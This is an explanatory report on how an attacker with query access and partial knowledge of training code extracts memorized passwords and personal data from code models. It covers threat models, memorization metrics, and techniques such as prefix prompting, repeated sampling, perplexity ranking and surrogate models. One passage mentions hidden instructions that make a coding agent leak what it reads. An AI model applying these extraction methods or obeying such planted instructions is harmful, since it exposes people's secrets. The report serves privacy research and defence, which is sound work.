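# Extracting private data from commercial code models: the attacker with input-output access and partial knowledge of the training code

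## How can private data come out of a code model?

A code model is a large language model that people use to write or complete program code. In *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2023) count both the specialised coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the general chatbot ChatGPT as code models. Companies train these models on large collections of source code, much of it from public repositories on code-sharing sites such as GitHub. Programmers sometimes leave private data in that code by mistake, such as a customer's record in a test or a password in a settings file. A model trained on such a file may later output the same string to someone who has never seen it. Researchers call it extraction when someone gets a model to output memorized training data and recognises it as such.

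Most studies of this risk assume an attacker who can send text to the model and read its output but cannot see its internals, and who already has some of the code it was trained on. How much private data that attacker could extract depends on how a string ends up in the model.

### One file, one token at a time

Take a settings file from the billing service of an invented bookseller:

```
# billing service, production settings
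# questions to Mara Ellwood, mara@kestrelbooks.example
DB_HOST = "db.kestrelbooks.example"
DB_USER = "billing"
DB_PASSWORD = "vK7quarry19Tmz4"
```

Real files like this are common. *Pushed by Accident* (2022) studied how developers handle secrets in repositories. All 14 interviewees who described leaks blamed values written directly into source code or configuration files, and 12 had leaked something through a public repository. GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection software, reports that in 2025 it found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for MCP, a protocol that connects AI assistants to outside tools.

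Before training, software cuts the file into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is then a product, which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, write out with the chain rule:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

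The loss is the negative logarithm of that product. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss on the training files.

Most of the billing file is easy for the model to predict because thousands of other files contain the same patterns, such as `WORD` after `DB_PASS` or a closing quotation mark after an opening one. Suppose the password splits into six tokens, and a model that hasn't been trained on the file gives each of them a probability of one in a thousand. The whole password then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and its tokens add about 41 to the loss. If training later raises each token's probability to 0.9, the password's probability rises to about 0.53 and its contribution to the loss falls to about 0.6. The loss can fall this way only if the weights store this particular string, because general knowledge of programming doesn't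 make `quarry19` more likely than `harbor62`.

Training does not distinguish a convention worth learning from a password. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training objective applies to each token of an access key exactly as it does to any other token. Carlini and colleagues go further, saying that the optimal solution to the training task is to memorize what follows every prefix (the text that comes before a given string) in the training set.

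Large models can leak training data even though they do not overfit, meaning that they predict unseen text almost as well as the text they trained on. Many researchers used to think that the lack of overfitting made them safe. The training loss of OpenAI's GPT-2 was only about 10% below its test loss, but that figure is an average, and a few strings can still have abnormally low loss. In the first extraction attack on GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues recovered, among other things, a random 87-character string that appeared ten times in one training document and in no others.

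Those ten repetitions matter because models are more likely to memorize text they see often. The cleanest evidence comes from Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, who inserted chosen texts between 0 and 256 times into training corpora of 100 billion or 500 billion tokens and compared the resulting models. The same number of copies led to weaker memorization in the larger corpus, and models with 8 billion parameters needed fewer copies to memorize a text than models with 1 billion. When the inserted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer retained them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it reproduced more of them than when they were spread over the whole run. For code, *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) also reports that models were more likely to memorize frequent snippets, although they memorized some rarer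 and more complex ones too.

So a password that has spread through copies of a repository is more likely to be extracted than one that appears once, in a single file, in a huge corpus. Frequency isn't the only factor, though. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) describes a small model, of 20 million parameters, trained on more English text than it could hold. The examples it memorized most strongly contained extremely rare tokens, and it could reproduce one whole Japanese sequence from a single token. It is unclear how far this applies to credentials, since a password is usually an odd arrangement of ordinary fragments. Zhao and colleagues argue that distinctive surroundings, such as a provider's name or a web address, can help a model retain even a random key. In the billing file, the host name would help in this way because it occurs in very few places and is always followed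 by the same password.

Nobody can open the finished model and look the password up. The authors of that point put it plainly in legal terms: 

in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) they write that one typically cannot identify where or how a model stores particular information, memorized training data included. The memory shows only as an unusually high probability for a specific sequence. A provider can search a folder for passwords before training, but it has no comparable way to search the weights afterwards.

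### What follows the quotation mark

An attacker can prompt the model with everything in the file up to the opening quotation mark after `DB_PASSWORD =`. The model may continue with the real password, `vK7quarry19Tmz4`, or with a placeholder common in tutorials, such as `your_password_here`. It may also make up a password based on what passwords generally look like, such as `rT4harbor62Qwn8`, which has the right length and mix of characters but doesn't work.

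Placeholders are fairly easy to spot, but an invented value can look like a real one to anyone who lacks the file. Real secrets are hard to identify by appearance even in real conversations. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched people's prompts to chatbots for exposed keys. After software removed the placeholders, 209 conversations remained, and manual inspection found actual secrets in 111 of them. Studies of extraction therefore need further checks, such as membership inference, which tests whether a given piece of data was in the training corpus.

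Memorization also differs from extraction. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines memorization as the model assigning unusually high probability to a training sequence, and extraction as reproducing that sequence in the output through prompting. Some memorized strings don't come out reliably under any prompt, and not every training string that comes out counts as extraction. For example, `your_password_here` is certainly in the corpus, but any competent model would produce it without having memorized it, so its appearance in the output reveals nothing about the bookseller.

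*Scrub It Out!* (2025), a paper on removing sensitive data from code models, defines *verbatim memorization* by two conditions. The string must be the model's most probable continuation of some prefix, and that prefix followed by the string must occur in the training corpus. For the billing file, the string is all fifteen characters of the password, in order.

*Near-verbatim memorization* also counts outputs that differ from the training text by no more than a set distance. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Given the prefix, Llama 1 13B produced the exact continuation with probability 0.1431,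 or about one time in seven. Two slightly altered versions had probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671, so together the three put the near-verbatim risk at 0.3579 or higher. Choosing the most likely token at every step produced one of the altered versions, so a test that accepted only an exact match from that procedure would have recorded no extraction.

How inexact a match can be and still count depends on the data. A street address with one misspelt word still leads to the house, but a password with one wrong character fails. With whole functions, a near match may not show memorization, because two programmers may write nearly the same code. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) counted a function as near-verbatim when its score for overlapping runs of tokens reached 0.75. OLMo-3-32B reached that score on 1.6% of the functions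 in one Python set, but an earlier version, from before the training phase that used this set, already reached it on 1.2%. Boilerplate, or similar code seen earlier in training, may account for most of the matches.

Carlini and colleagues define a string as *k-eidetic memorized* if it is extractable and occurs in at most *k* training documents. Because *k* counts documents, the 87-character string has *k* = 1 even though it appears ten times. If three people had copied the bookseller's repository and all four versions of the file had stayed in the corpus, the password would have *k* = 4. GPT-2 also memorized the MIT software licence, which occurs thousands of times, and this harms nobody. A low *k* suggests that few people had the string before the model produced it. It does not measure how sensitive the string is, and outsiders usually cannot compute it for a commercial model because the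 corpus is closed.

### Identifiable, private and secret data

Research on code models mostly sorts personal information into the classes from *CodexLeaks* (Niu, Mirza and colleagues, 2023), a study of the model then behind GitHub Copilot. In *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same classes except gender, education and social media accounts, which they rarely saw in real leaks from code.

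| Class | Examples in the revised scheme | In the bookseller's code |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | Name, address, email, phone number, date of birth | Mara Ellwood's name and email in the comment |
| Private | Identity number, medical record, bank statement, political affiliation | None in this file; a customer's bank details in test data would count |
| Secret | Password, PIN or token, secret key, credit card number, user name, biometric data | The database password and user name |

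The borders between the classes are somewhat arbitrary. A credit card number counts as secret while a bank statement counts as private, and a user name counts as secret although many sites display it to everyone. A study's total for the secret class is therefore not the number of working credentials.

The harm a leak can do also depends on the class of data. The bookseller can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but a customer cannot change a date of birth. Mara's email address was never confidential, since she put it in the comment so that colleagues could reach her. Any harm from leaking it comes from the address appearing somewhere else. Carlini and colleagues treat this as a breach of "contextual integrity", meaning that information leaves the setting for which someone shared it.

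### What a threat model is for

A threat model states what an attacker wants, can do and already knows. *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2023), a survey of privacy attacks, describes the usual parties as an institution that holds a sensitive dataset and a model, and an adversary who tries to learn about the dataset through services built on the model. It sorts attacks by the adversary's knowledge and goal. For example, one adversary may want to reconstruct Mara's password exactly, while another may want to find out whether her file was in the corpus.

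A test result is hard to interpret without a statement of the attacker's access. A researcher with the model's weights might recover a password that a subscriber typing into an editor could not, and both results would be correct. Whether a defence works also depends on the attacker's access. A filter on the service's output may stop the subscriber, but it does nothing against someone who runs a copy of the model without the filter.

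### Leaks that are not extraction

In extraction, the model memorizes the password from the file in its training corpus, stores it in its weights, and later reproduces it in generated text. The attacker needs no access to the bookseller's systems. Once a model has memorized the password, only changing it helps, because deleting the line from the repository leaves the model as it was.

Private data can also leak through a breach of the provider's servers. An intruder who copies the stored corpus or the logs of customers' requests can read the password directly from the files, without running the model. The defenses are ordinary computer security measures, such as access controls and encryption.

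When text leaks from another user's session, the fault is in the service around the model. Suppose one of Mara's colleagues pastes the settings file into a chat, and a bug shows part of that chat to a stranger. The text came from a stored conversation and may never have been in the model's weights.

Theft from the user's own open project is the easiest of these to mistake for extraction, because the model outputs the secret in both cases. A coding assistant reads the files its user has open. If it fills in `vK7quarry19Tmz4` in a second settings file, it has most likely copied the value from its input. Such copying is not evidence of memorization. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, when asked to repeat passages, reproduced text from outside its training data at the same rate as training text. The copying becomes theft when an outsider gets the assistant to pass on what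 it has read, for instance by hiding instructions in material it processes. GitGuardian lists this danger for Copilot's agent mode. That attacker needs some way to reach Mara's current work, whereas an extraction attacker needs only an account with the provider.

These routes can connect over time, because data from a coding session may later be used for training. Meeus and colleagues note that model developers increasingly draw training data from users' coding sessions. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) says the company does not train on the stored contents of private repositories. However, the policy change it announces, in effect since April 24, 2026, allows training on prompts, suggestions and code snippets from individual consumer accounts whose owners have not opted out, even when those arise during work in a private repository. A password from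 a private project could enter a training corpus this way, but an attacker could extract it only after a later model had trained on it.

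## What does this threat model assume about the attacker?

An account with the provider gives the attacker access, but the danger to the bookseller also depends on whether the attacker wants this particular password or would take any, and on how much of the bookseller's code the attacker has already read. A threat model for extraction therefore has to specify the attacker's goal and knowledge as well as their access. It also needs a test of success, which determines, for example, whether a list of 500 candidates that includes the real password counts.

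### From GPT-2 to code models

The threat model in studies of code models goes back to the GPT-2 study by Carlini and colleagues. Their attacker had "black-box input-output access", and so could compute the probability the model gives to any sequence and get its next-word predictions, but couldn't see the weights or hidden states. The goal was to extract memorized text of any kind. They excluded attacks on specific people because they wanted to study memorization in general, not to build an attack that could be aimed at real users. Their attacker also used no knowledge of the training data, which OpenAI had never released. Carlini and colleagues considered this an advantage because they couldn't accidentally design an attack that relied on that knowledge.

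In 2023 Niu and colleagues adapted this threat model to Codex, OpenAI's model for Copilot. They narrowed the goal to extracting personal information. The attacker had to write prompts likely to produce it and then work out which outputs were real leaks. The attacker could see the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position through Codex's interface, and could set the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens.

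Niu and colleagues also assumed that attackers "may have partial access to code sequences from the training data". They called this realistic because training a large code model without open-source code is practically impossible.

In May 2026, Ge and colleagues kept the assumptions that the attacker has input-output access and partial access to the training code. They added that the attacker also has "prior knowledge specifically regarding the privacy information involved in the code snippets". They do not say that the attacker can see log probabilities or control the temperature, and they left the temperature at each model's default in their tests.

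Between 2023 and 2026, the assumed attacker lost some access and gained some knowledge. The lost access matters most for telling real leaks from invented ones. Log probabilities are an unreliable hint about whether a model is reproducing a string from its training data or inventing one, and an attacker who sees only text needs another way to tell.

In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues also assumed that the attacker reads only generated text, but their attacker is an outsider who knows less than the one Ge and colleagues describe. The outsider doesn't have the exact code that surrounded a secret in training, and starts from the standard snippet for calling a provider's service, which is usually public. Zhao and colleagues point out that owners auditing their own code already have the exact context.

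### The threat model in symbols

Niu and colleagues and Ge and colleagues state their threat models only in words. In symbols, let

- *D* be the training corpus and *P* the set of private strings in it;
- *K* be the code from *D*, or close copies of it, that the attacker already holds;
- *f* be the model, to which the attacker can send any prompt *x* and read the output *f*(*x*);
- *S* be the set of strings that the attacker finally picks out as real private data.

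The attacker succeeds with a string *s* if

*s* ∈ *S*, *s* ∈ *P*, and *s* does not occur in *K*.

The condition *s* ∈ *S* means the attacker has to recognise the secret as well as obtain it. If a programmer setting up a database gets `vK7quarry19Tmz4` as a suggestion, takes it for a dummy value and deletes it, the model has leaked a password but nobody has extracted it. Leaks do happen without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorized training example among 1,000 sample outputs that OpenAI had published for GPT-3.

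The condition *s* ∈ *P* rules out invented values such as `rT4harbor62Qwn8`. The last condition rules out strings that the attacker already had. Without it, an attacker could give the model a private string, have the model repeat it, and count that as extraction. Carlini and colleagues noticed this problem in their own definition, which called a string extractable if some prefix makes the model produce it. Many models will repeat any sentence on request, so every string would qualify. To avoid this, Carlini and colleagues used only short prefixes.

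An attacker could still cheat by reporting everything the model produces. Let *T* be the strings in *P* that don't occur in *K*. Two ratios then describe how well the attacker did:

recall = |*S* ∩ *T*| / |*T*|

precision = |*S* ∩ *T*| / |*S*|

Recall is the share of the unknown private strings that the attacker finds, and precision is the share of the strings they report that are real. If the attacker reports 500 candidates and only the bookseller's password is real, the precision is 0.2%. That might be enough for an attacker who could try all 500 on the bookseller's database, but neither threat model mentions such access. Niu and colleagues did not try to log in with any credential they found.

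In *Gotcha! This Model Uses My Code!*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) expressed a partial-knowledge assumption for membership inference on code models in mathematical notation. They divided the target model's training set into the part the attacker has and the rest. The attacker trains a surrogate, a separate model that stands in for the target, on the known part and uses it to learn how a model's output differs between code it has trained on and code it hasn't.

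Yang et al. also varied what the attacker knows about the model itself. In the best case for the attacker, the surrogate has the target's architecture and the same pre-training data. In the worst case, the attacker knows neither, so the surrogate is an LSTM, an older type of network. Niu et al. and Ge et al. assume the attacker can't see the model's internals but don't say whether the attacker knows its architecture.

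### How much code is "partial"?

Neither of the two statements for code models says how large *K* is, or how it relates to the string that the attacker wants. At least three different people would qualify:

- someone who has downloaded a million public files, none of them from the bookseller;
- someone who has the current version of the billing file, from which the bookseller has removed the password, although the model trained on the old version;
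- someone who has the old version, with the password in it.

For extraction, how close *K* comes to the missing string matters more than how large *K* is. The person with a million files holds by far the largest share of the corpus, but knows only what settings files usually look like. The person with the cleaned-up file holds just a few lines of code, which include the exact text that came before the password.

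Yang and colleagues measured the attacker's knowledge by the share of the training set the attacker had, and found that the attacker's accuracy rose with that share. This measure suits their question better than it suits extraction, because a classifier that sorts code into "trained on" and "not trained on" improves with more examples of each. More files from strangers would not necessarily help an attacker extract a particular person's password.

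Niu and colleagues tested prompts that required several levels of knowledge. For some, they searched GitHub for files containing private data and cut each file off just before the private string or partway into it. They had the whole file, but simulated an attacker who had only the beginning. This is a fair way to find out what a person with the cleaned-up billing file could extract, but it doesn't show how often anyone is in that position. They wrote 80 of the 512 prompts by hand and generated another 370 from templates, so most of their tests didn't need the partial access to training code that this threat model assumes.

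### Does the attacker already have the secret?

The phrase that Ge and colleagues added in 2026 is ambiguous. "Prior knowledge" about the private information in a snippet could mean knowing what kind of information it is, so that the attacker expects a password after `DB_PASSWORD =` and knows roughly what passwords look like. It could also mean having read the actual values.

On that second reading, the attacker already has `vK7quarry19Tmz4`, so seeing it in the output reveals only that the model has memorized it. The condition that *s* does not occur in *K* excludes this case. The reading would also bring back a limitation of earlier work. Carlini and colleagues described earlier extraction attacks as limited to small models in artificial training setups or to cases where the adversary already knew the secret, and they aimed to overcome both limitations.

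Ge and colleagues' method fits the first reading much better. They treat the original context of the private data as unknown and approximate it with realistic programming tasks. The hints in their prompts come at first from known patterns and public samples of private data, and later also from leaks they confirmed in earlier runs. But some of these hints are complete strings, so a count of leaks has to exclude any that the model may have copied from its prompt.

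The owner of a secret can still benefit from testing whether a model reveals it. *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification* (2022) describes a threat model in which someone has part of a record and tries to recover the remaining tokens through a model. That person may be a malicious attacker, or someone checking whether a company used their data without permission or failed to delete it on request. The study concentrates on the owner, who, unlike the attacker, can plant random sequences in the data beforehand. If the model later outputs one, it almost certainly trained on that data. The bookseller could do the same with a fake password, but the success rate of such an audit would not show how often a stranger would succeed.

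### An attacker who knows none of the training code

Some researchers reject the assumption of partial knowledge altogether. Many companies fine-tune a model on their own unpublished code, meaning that they train an existing model further on a smaller set for a particular purpose, and outsiders are unlikely to have any of that code. Russodivito, Spina and colleagues, in *Black-Box Reconstruction Attacks on LLMs* (2024), therefore tested an attacker who has no knowledge of the training set. The target was a model that writes a one-line summary of a piece of code. The attack works in three steps:

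1. The attacker collects public code, in this case 722,067 Java snippets, and has the target model summarise each one.
2. The attacker trains an inverse model on the resulting pairs, so that it learns to write code from a summary.
3. The attacker gives the inverse model a summary that might match a function in the secret training set, and hopes to get that function back.

The attack mostly failed. The reconstructed code averaged below 0.1 against the originals on BLEU, which scores overlapping runs of tokens from 0 to 1. The attack worked best on methods of about three lines. For example, from the summary "Adds new attribute", the inverse model produced the original method with `addAttribute` in place of `putAttribute`. A competent programmer might have written the same method from that summary, so even this success is weak evidence of a leak.

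These experiments also favored the attacker, who got the exact summaries from the training set. Russodivito and colleagues acknowledge that this relaxes their own assumption and treat the result as an upper bound. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2026), a follow-up by Spina, Russodivito and colleagues, attacked a newer model, CodeT5+, using both the original summaries and GPT-3.5 paraphrases of them. Full reconstruction again failed in most cases, but the attack recovered some sensitive details, such as calls to a company's internal functions, in about 3–17% of cases with the original summaries and 3–9% with the paraphrases. Because the paraphrases were based on real training summaries, the attacker still knew roughly what the hidden functions did. An attacker who had to guess that too would probably do worse.

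If the bookseller's code had been in such a training set, an attacker might ask the inverse model for code that "connects to the billing database". The inverse model would probably return a working connection with a placeholder for the password. The target model outputs only summaries, so the attacker could get the password only if a summary contained it. The attack's failure therefore doesn't show that an attacker without any training code would also fail against a model that writes code.

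### Access to the weights, and what "black box" means

At the other extreme, the attacker has the model itself. Smith and colleagues call this white-box access and define it as full knowledge of the architecture, parameters and gradients (the values used to adjust each weight during training). An insider might have this access, and everyone has it if the developer publishes the model. With the weights, an attacker could compute the exact probability of any candidate password without paying per query or having the output filtered. The attacker would still need to know or guess what text to put before the password.

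An attacker's access to a model and knowledge of its training data can vary independently. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes open models, whose weights and training data are both public, from semi-closed models, whose weights are public but whose training data is not. In closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, both are secret. Three of the five models that Ge and colleagues tested as "commercial" (GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) have public weights, so a real attacker on those models would not be limited to inputs and outputs.

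Researchers use "black box" for different combinations of access and knowledge. Smith and colleagues' black-box attacker can obtain or estimate the probability of any sequence. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, by Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), a black-box attacker can only prompt the model and sample its outputs, and has no additional data. The paper calls an attacker "grey-box" if they also know the fine-tuning procedure and have a dataset similar to the secret one. Spina and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has part of the training set, although that code doesn't reveal the model's weights. By that usage, the attacker Niu and colleagues describe would be white-box. Two results for "black-box extraction" are comparable only if the attackers had the same access and knowledge.

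### Extraction, reconstruction and inference

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, give the most exact account of how the attacker's knowledge changes the task. They define three games. In each one a challenger draws a dataset and trains a model on it, and an attacker who can query the model tries to recover personal data. The games differ in what else the attacker has:

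| Game | What the attacker has | Task with the bookseller's file |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | No text from the training set | Produce any personal data from the corpus, whether Mara Ellwood's or someone else's |
| Reconstruction | The file with the personal data blanked out | Fill in Mara's name |
| Inference | The blanked-out file and a list of names that includes hers | Pick the right name |

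In the extraction game, the score is recall, the expected share of the training set's personal data that the attacker lists. The list can't be longer than the true number of items, so the attacker can't win by listing every candidate. In the other two games, the score is the probability of giving the right answer.

Lukas and colleagues also define the attacker's *advantage* in extraction as the attacker's success minus the best success possible without querying the model. The same idea is useful in the inference game. If the list has 100 equally plausible names, a blind guess is right 1% of the time, so an attacker who is right 30% of the time has gained 29 percentage points from the model.

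A related problem is that a model may infer personal data from the prompt. If the attacker blanks out Mara's name but leaves `mara@kestrelbooks.example` next to it, almost any model will output "Mara". Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on legal cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare providers. To deal with this problem, they discarded every item the model could already produce before fine-tuning.

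Their extraction attack on the largest model for which they report these figures recovered 23% of the personal data in the legal cases, with a precision of about 30%, so roughly seven in ten of the items the attacker collected were not in the training data. They also found that an attacker who only has to choose from a list of candidates is much more powerful than one who has to reconstruct the answer.

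The threat model for code covers more than one of these games because it doesn't specify *K*. An attacker with the cleaned-up billing file is playing the reconstruction game, while one with a million unrelated files is closer to playing the extraction game. The inference game suits data with few possible values, such as a political affiliation. It rarely suits passwords, because an attacker who has a short list containing the right password has little left to learn.

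In their introduction, Lukas and colleagues describe the extraction attacker as knowing nothing about the training data or its distribution. But in their formal game, the attacker knows the distribution, the training algorithm and the number of distinct personal items. The attacker also sees the probability of every possible next token, which is much more than the five log probabilities Codex provides.

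### Extractable and discoverable memorization

Two common measures of memorization also differ in what the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues call a training string *extractably memorized* if an adversary without access to the training set can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it exactly. A string is *discoverably memorized* if the model produces it exactly when prompted with the text that came before it in training.

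Suppose the model outputs the password in the billing file when given every line before it, but not when given any prompt an outsider would think of. The password is then discoverably memorized but not extractably memorized, and only an attacker with the cleaned-up file could get it.

Before 2023, the two measures gave very different results. Tests using prompts of about 50 tokens from the training data found that many models discoverably memorize around 1% of it, but the attack on GPT-2 verifiably recovered only about 0.00001% of the training set. One explanation was that true prefixes are far better prompts than anything an outsider can construct. Another was that outsiders were already extracting plenty of training data but could not verify it.

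To find out, Nasr and colleagues repeated the older attack on models with public training data. They prompted the models with random five-token pieces of Wikipedia and searched the training sets for the outputs, counting any exact match of at least 50 tokens. The second explanation was mostly correct. Much of the apparent benefit of having the corpus had come from being able to check the outputs against it. This supports Niu and colleagues' decision to make recognition half of the attacker's goal.

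True prefixes still helped. For the model GPT-Neo 6B, Nasr and colleagues compared the two measures on 16,647 training sequences:

| | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Extractable | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not extractable | 3,211 | 11,019 |

The attack without training data recovered only about 36% of the discoverable sequences, even after the model had generated several hundred billion tokens. OpenAI's price at the time for a comparable interface was $2,000 per billion tokens, so every hundred billion would have cost $200,000. With the true prefix, one query per sequence was enough, so knowing the training text can save an attacker a great many queries.

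It is uncertain how far these figures apply to credentials. The sequences came from a general corpus, and a rule that requires 50 matching tokens would miss a six-token password unless the text around it matched too.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes discoverable memorization as a loose upper bound on all memorization, and extraction attacks as a loose lower bound. The upper bound is only approximate, since 618 sequences in the table were extractable but not discoverable. Nasr and colleagues suspect this happened because the test for discoverable memorization made only one attempt per sequence, taking the most likely token at each step.

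*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) corrects for this with *(n, p)-discoverable extraction*, which asks whether *n* sampled attempts would produce the string at least once with probability *p* or more. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the condition is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ ≥ *p*

Suppose that the model, given the true prefix, produces the bookseller's password 5% of the time and usually writes a placeholder. A single attempt that always takes the most likely token would not find the password. Twenty sampled attempts would have a 64% chance of producing it at least once, and 45 attempts would have a 90% chance. The single-attempt measure therefore understates the risk to the bookseller from an attacker who can repeat a query.

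Outsiders can't directly measure discoverable memorization in a commercial code model, because they don't have the training corpus to take true prefixes from. They can take files from GitHub and assume that the model trained on them, as Niu and colleagues did for some of their prompts. If the model fails to complete a file, it may not have memorized the file, or it may never have trained on it.

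## What can an attacker see and do with only input-output access?

Companies sell code models through four main kinds of interface. An attacker who wants the bookseller's password could try any of them, but they differ in what reaches the model and what the attacker gets back.

| Interface | What reaches the model | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Inline completion in an editor | The code around the cursor, often with parts of other open files | A short suggestion, which the programmer accepts or ignores |
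| Chat | The user's messages and any attached files | A written answer, usually with code in it |
| API, through which another program calls the model | The caller's text and settings | The answer as structured data |
| Coding agent | A task, plus the files, command results and web pages the agent reads while working on it | Edited files and an account of the work |

The API suits an attacker best, because a script can send thousands of queries and the caller controls most of the input. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, an answer from the company's API can contain text or a refusal, citations of web pages and files, and optionally the log probabilities of the tokens.

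When Niu and colleagues tested Codex in 2023, the model continued whatever text it received, so an attacker could have sent the start of the billing file unchanged. The strongest current models no longer work this way. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model does not support the older completions interface, which took bare text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that the API rejects any request in which the caller writes the start of the model's reply.

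The attacker therefore has to paste the file into a message and ask the model to finish it. The model treats the file as material in a conversation, and the text just before its answer is no longer the text that came before the password in training. Zhao and colleagues stress that a prompt should match the true prefix as closely as possible, so this probably makes extraction harder, though it's unclear by how much. Inline completion keeps the text before the answer closer to what the model saw in training.

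### Log probabilities and sampling settings

Codex returned log probabilities, but most of the leading models no longer do. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings for log probabilities whenever the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they never return log probabilities. Developers can keep the settings with GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna if they turn reasoning off. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* also got log probabilities from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4 by turning reasoning off, although asking for two or more alternatives per token often caused a server error.

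In July 2025, Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later found that the feature had stopped working for the Gemini 3 previews. In J_Kvt's *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's forum, a developer asked about this and was told that it was intended and that 3.X models no longer return log probabilities.

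Providers have also taken away most control over sampling, the process by which a model picks each token. Niu and colleagues tuned the temperature for each prompt. OpenAI's reasoning models don't accept a temperature, and Anthropic tells callers of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave it out. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* states that the temperature for an earlier version must be 1.0 or unset. At 1.0, the model picks tokens according to the probabilities it computed. An attacker can't lower the temperature to see the most likely answer or raise it to get more variety.

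Zhao and colleagues describe commercial interfaces as returning only generated text. This is true of GPT-6 Astra but not of every commercial model. An attacker could instead choose GPT-6 Luna, which returns more than generated text when reasoning is off. However, Luna is presumably a smaller model, and smaller models need more copies of a string to memorize it.

### What perplexity measures

Log probabilities let an attacker rank candidates, most simply by perplexity. This is a measure of how uncertain the model was, on average, about each token in a sequence:

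perplexity(x₁, …, xₙ) = exp(−(1/n) × Σᵢ log Pr(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 50 means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Dividing by *n* makes long and short strings comparable.

Suppose a model has seen the billing file in training, and an attacker collects three answers to the same prompt. The probabilities here are invented:

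| Candidate | Probabilities of its tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| `your_password_here` | 0.60, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 | 1.17 |
| `vK7quarry19Tmz4` | 0.08, 0.90, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 1.65 |
| `rT4harbor62Qwn8` | 0.02, 0.05, 0.01, 0.10, 0.03, 0.02 | 34.4 |

For the real password, the natural logarithms of the six probabilities add up to about −3.0. Dividing by six gives −0.5, and exp(0.5) is about 1.65.

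The attacker can rule out the placeholder just by reading it. Of the two strings that look like passwords, the real one has a perplexity about twenty times lower. The model rarely generates the first token of the real password, but when it does, it assigns each remaining token a probability close to 1, which is hard to explain unless it has memorized the string.

If the model returns only text, the attacker has two plausible passwords and no way to rank them. The attacker also can't see the likely alternatives to the model's output. When the model answers with the placeholder, a list of the top five tokens might show the first piece of the password at 8%, and the attacker could try continuing from it. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about API keys, where it is hard to tell which partial keys are worth pursuing without probabilities. They therefore train a local model on the target's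 answers and read the probabilities from that.

Low perplexity doesn't prove that a string came from the training corpus, as the placeholder shows. Niu and colleagues used a more elaborate membership inference test instead of plain perplexity scores. But their test also used token probabilities, so it would not work unmodified on a model that returns only text.

### Repeating and varying the query

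An attacker can recover some of the missing information by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each output appears. In the example, the model produces the real password about 5% of the time, so that password should appear about ten times in 200 attempts. The invented password has a probability of about six in ten billion and will almost certainly never appear twice. A string that recurs is therefore a better candidate than one that appears once, although a model can also invent the same string repeatedly.

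Counting only works for strings that the model produces fairly often. If the password had a probability of one in 100,000, the attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it even once.

The attacker can also change the prompt. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) argues that most tests underestimate attackers by trying one prompt on one model. The paper uses 100,000 sequences from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models. Its usual test gives the model 50 tokens and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. The paper then varies the prompts, the size of the model and the stage of training, and counts a sequence as extracted if any combination works.

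Small changes to the prompt extracted over 20% more data. Access to several versions of the model raised the extraction rate by up to 1.5 times, and combining the attacks raised it by up to two times. Longer prompts worked better on average, but some sequences could be extracted only with shorter ones. But removing or masking random tokens in the prompt sharply reduced extraction, which matters for an attacker whose copy of a file has gaps.

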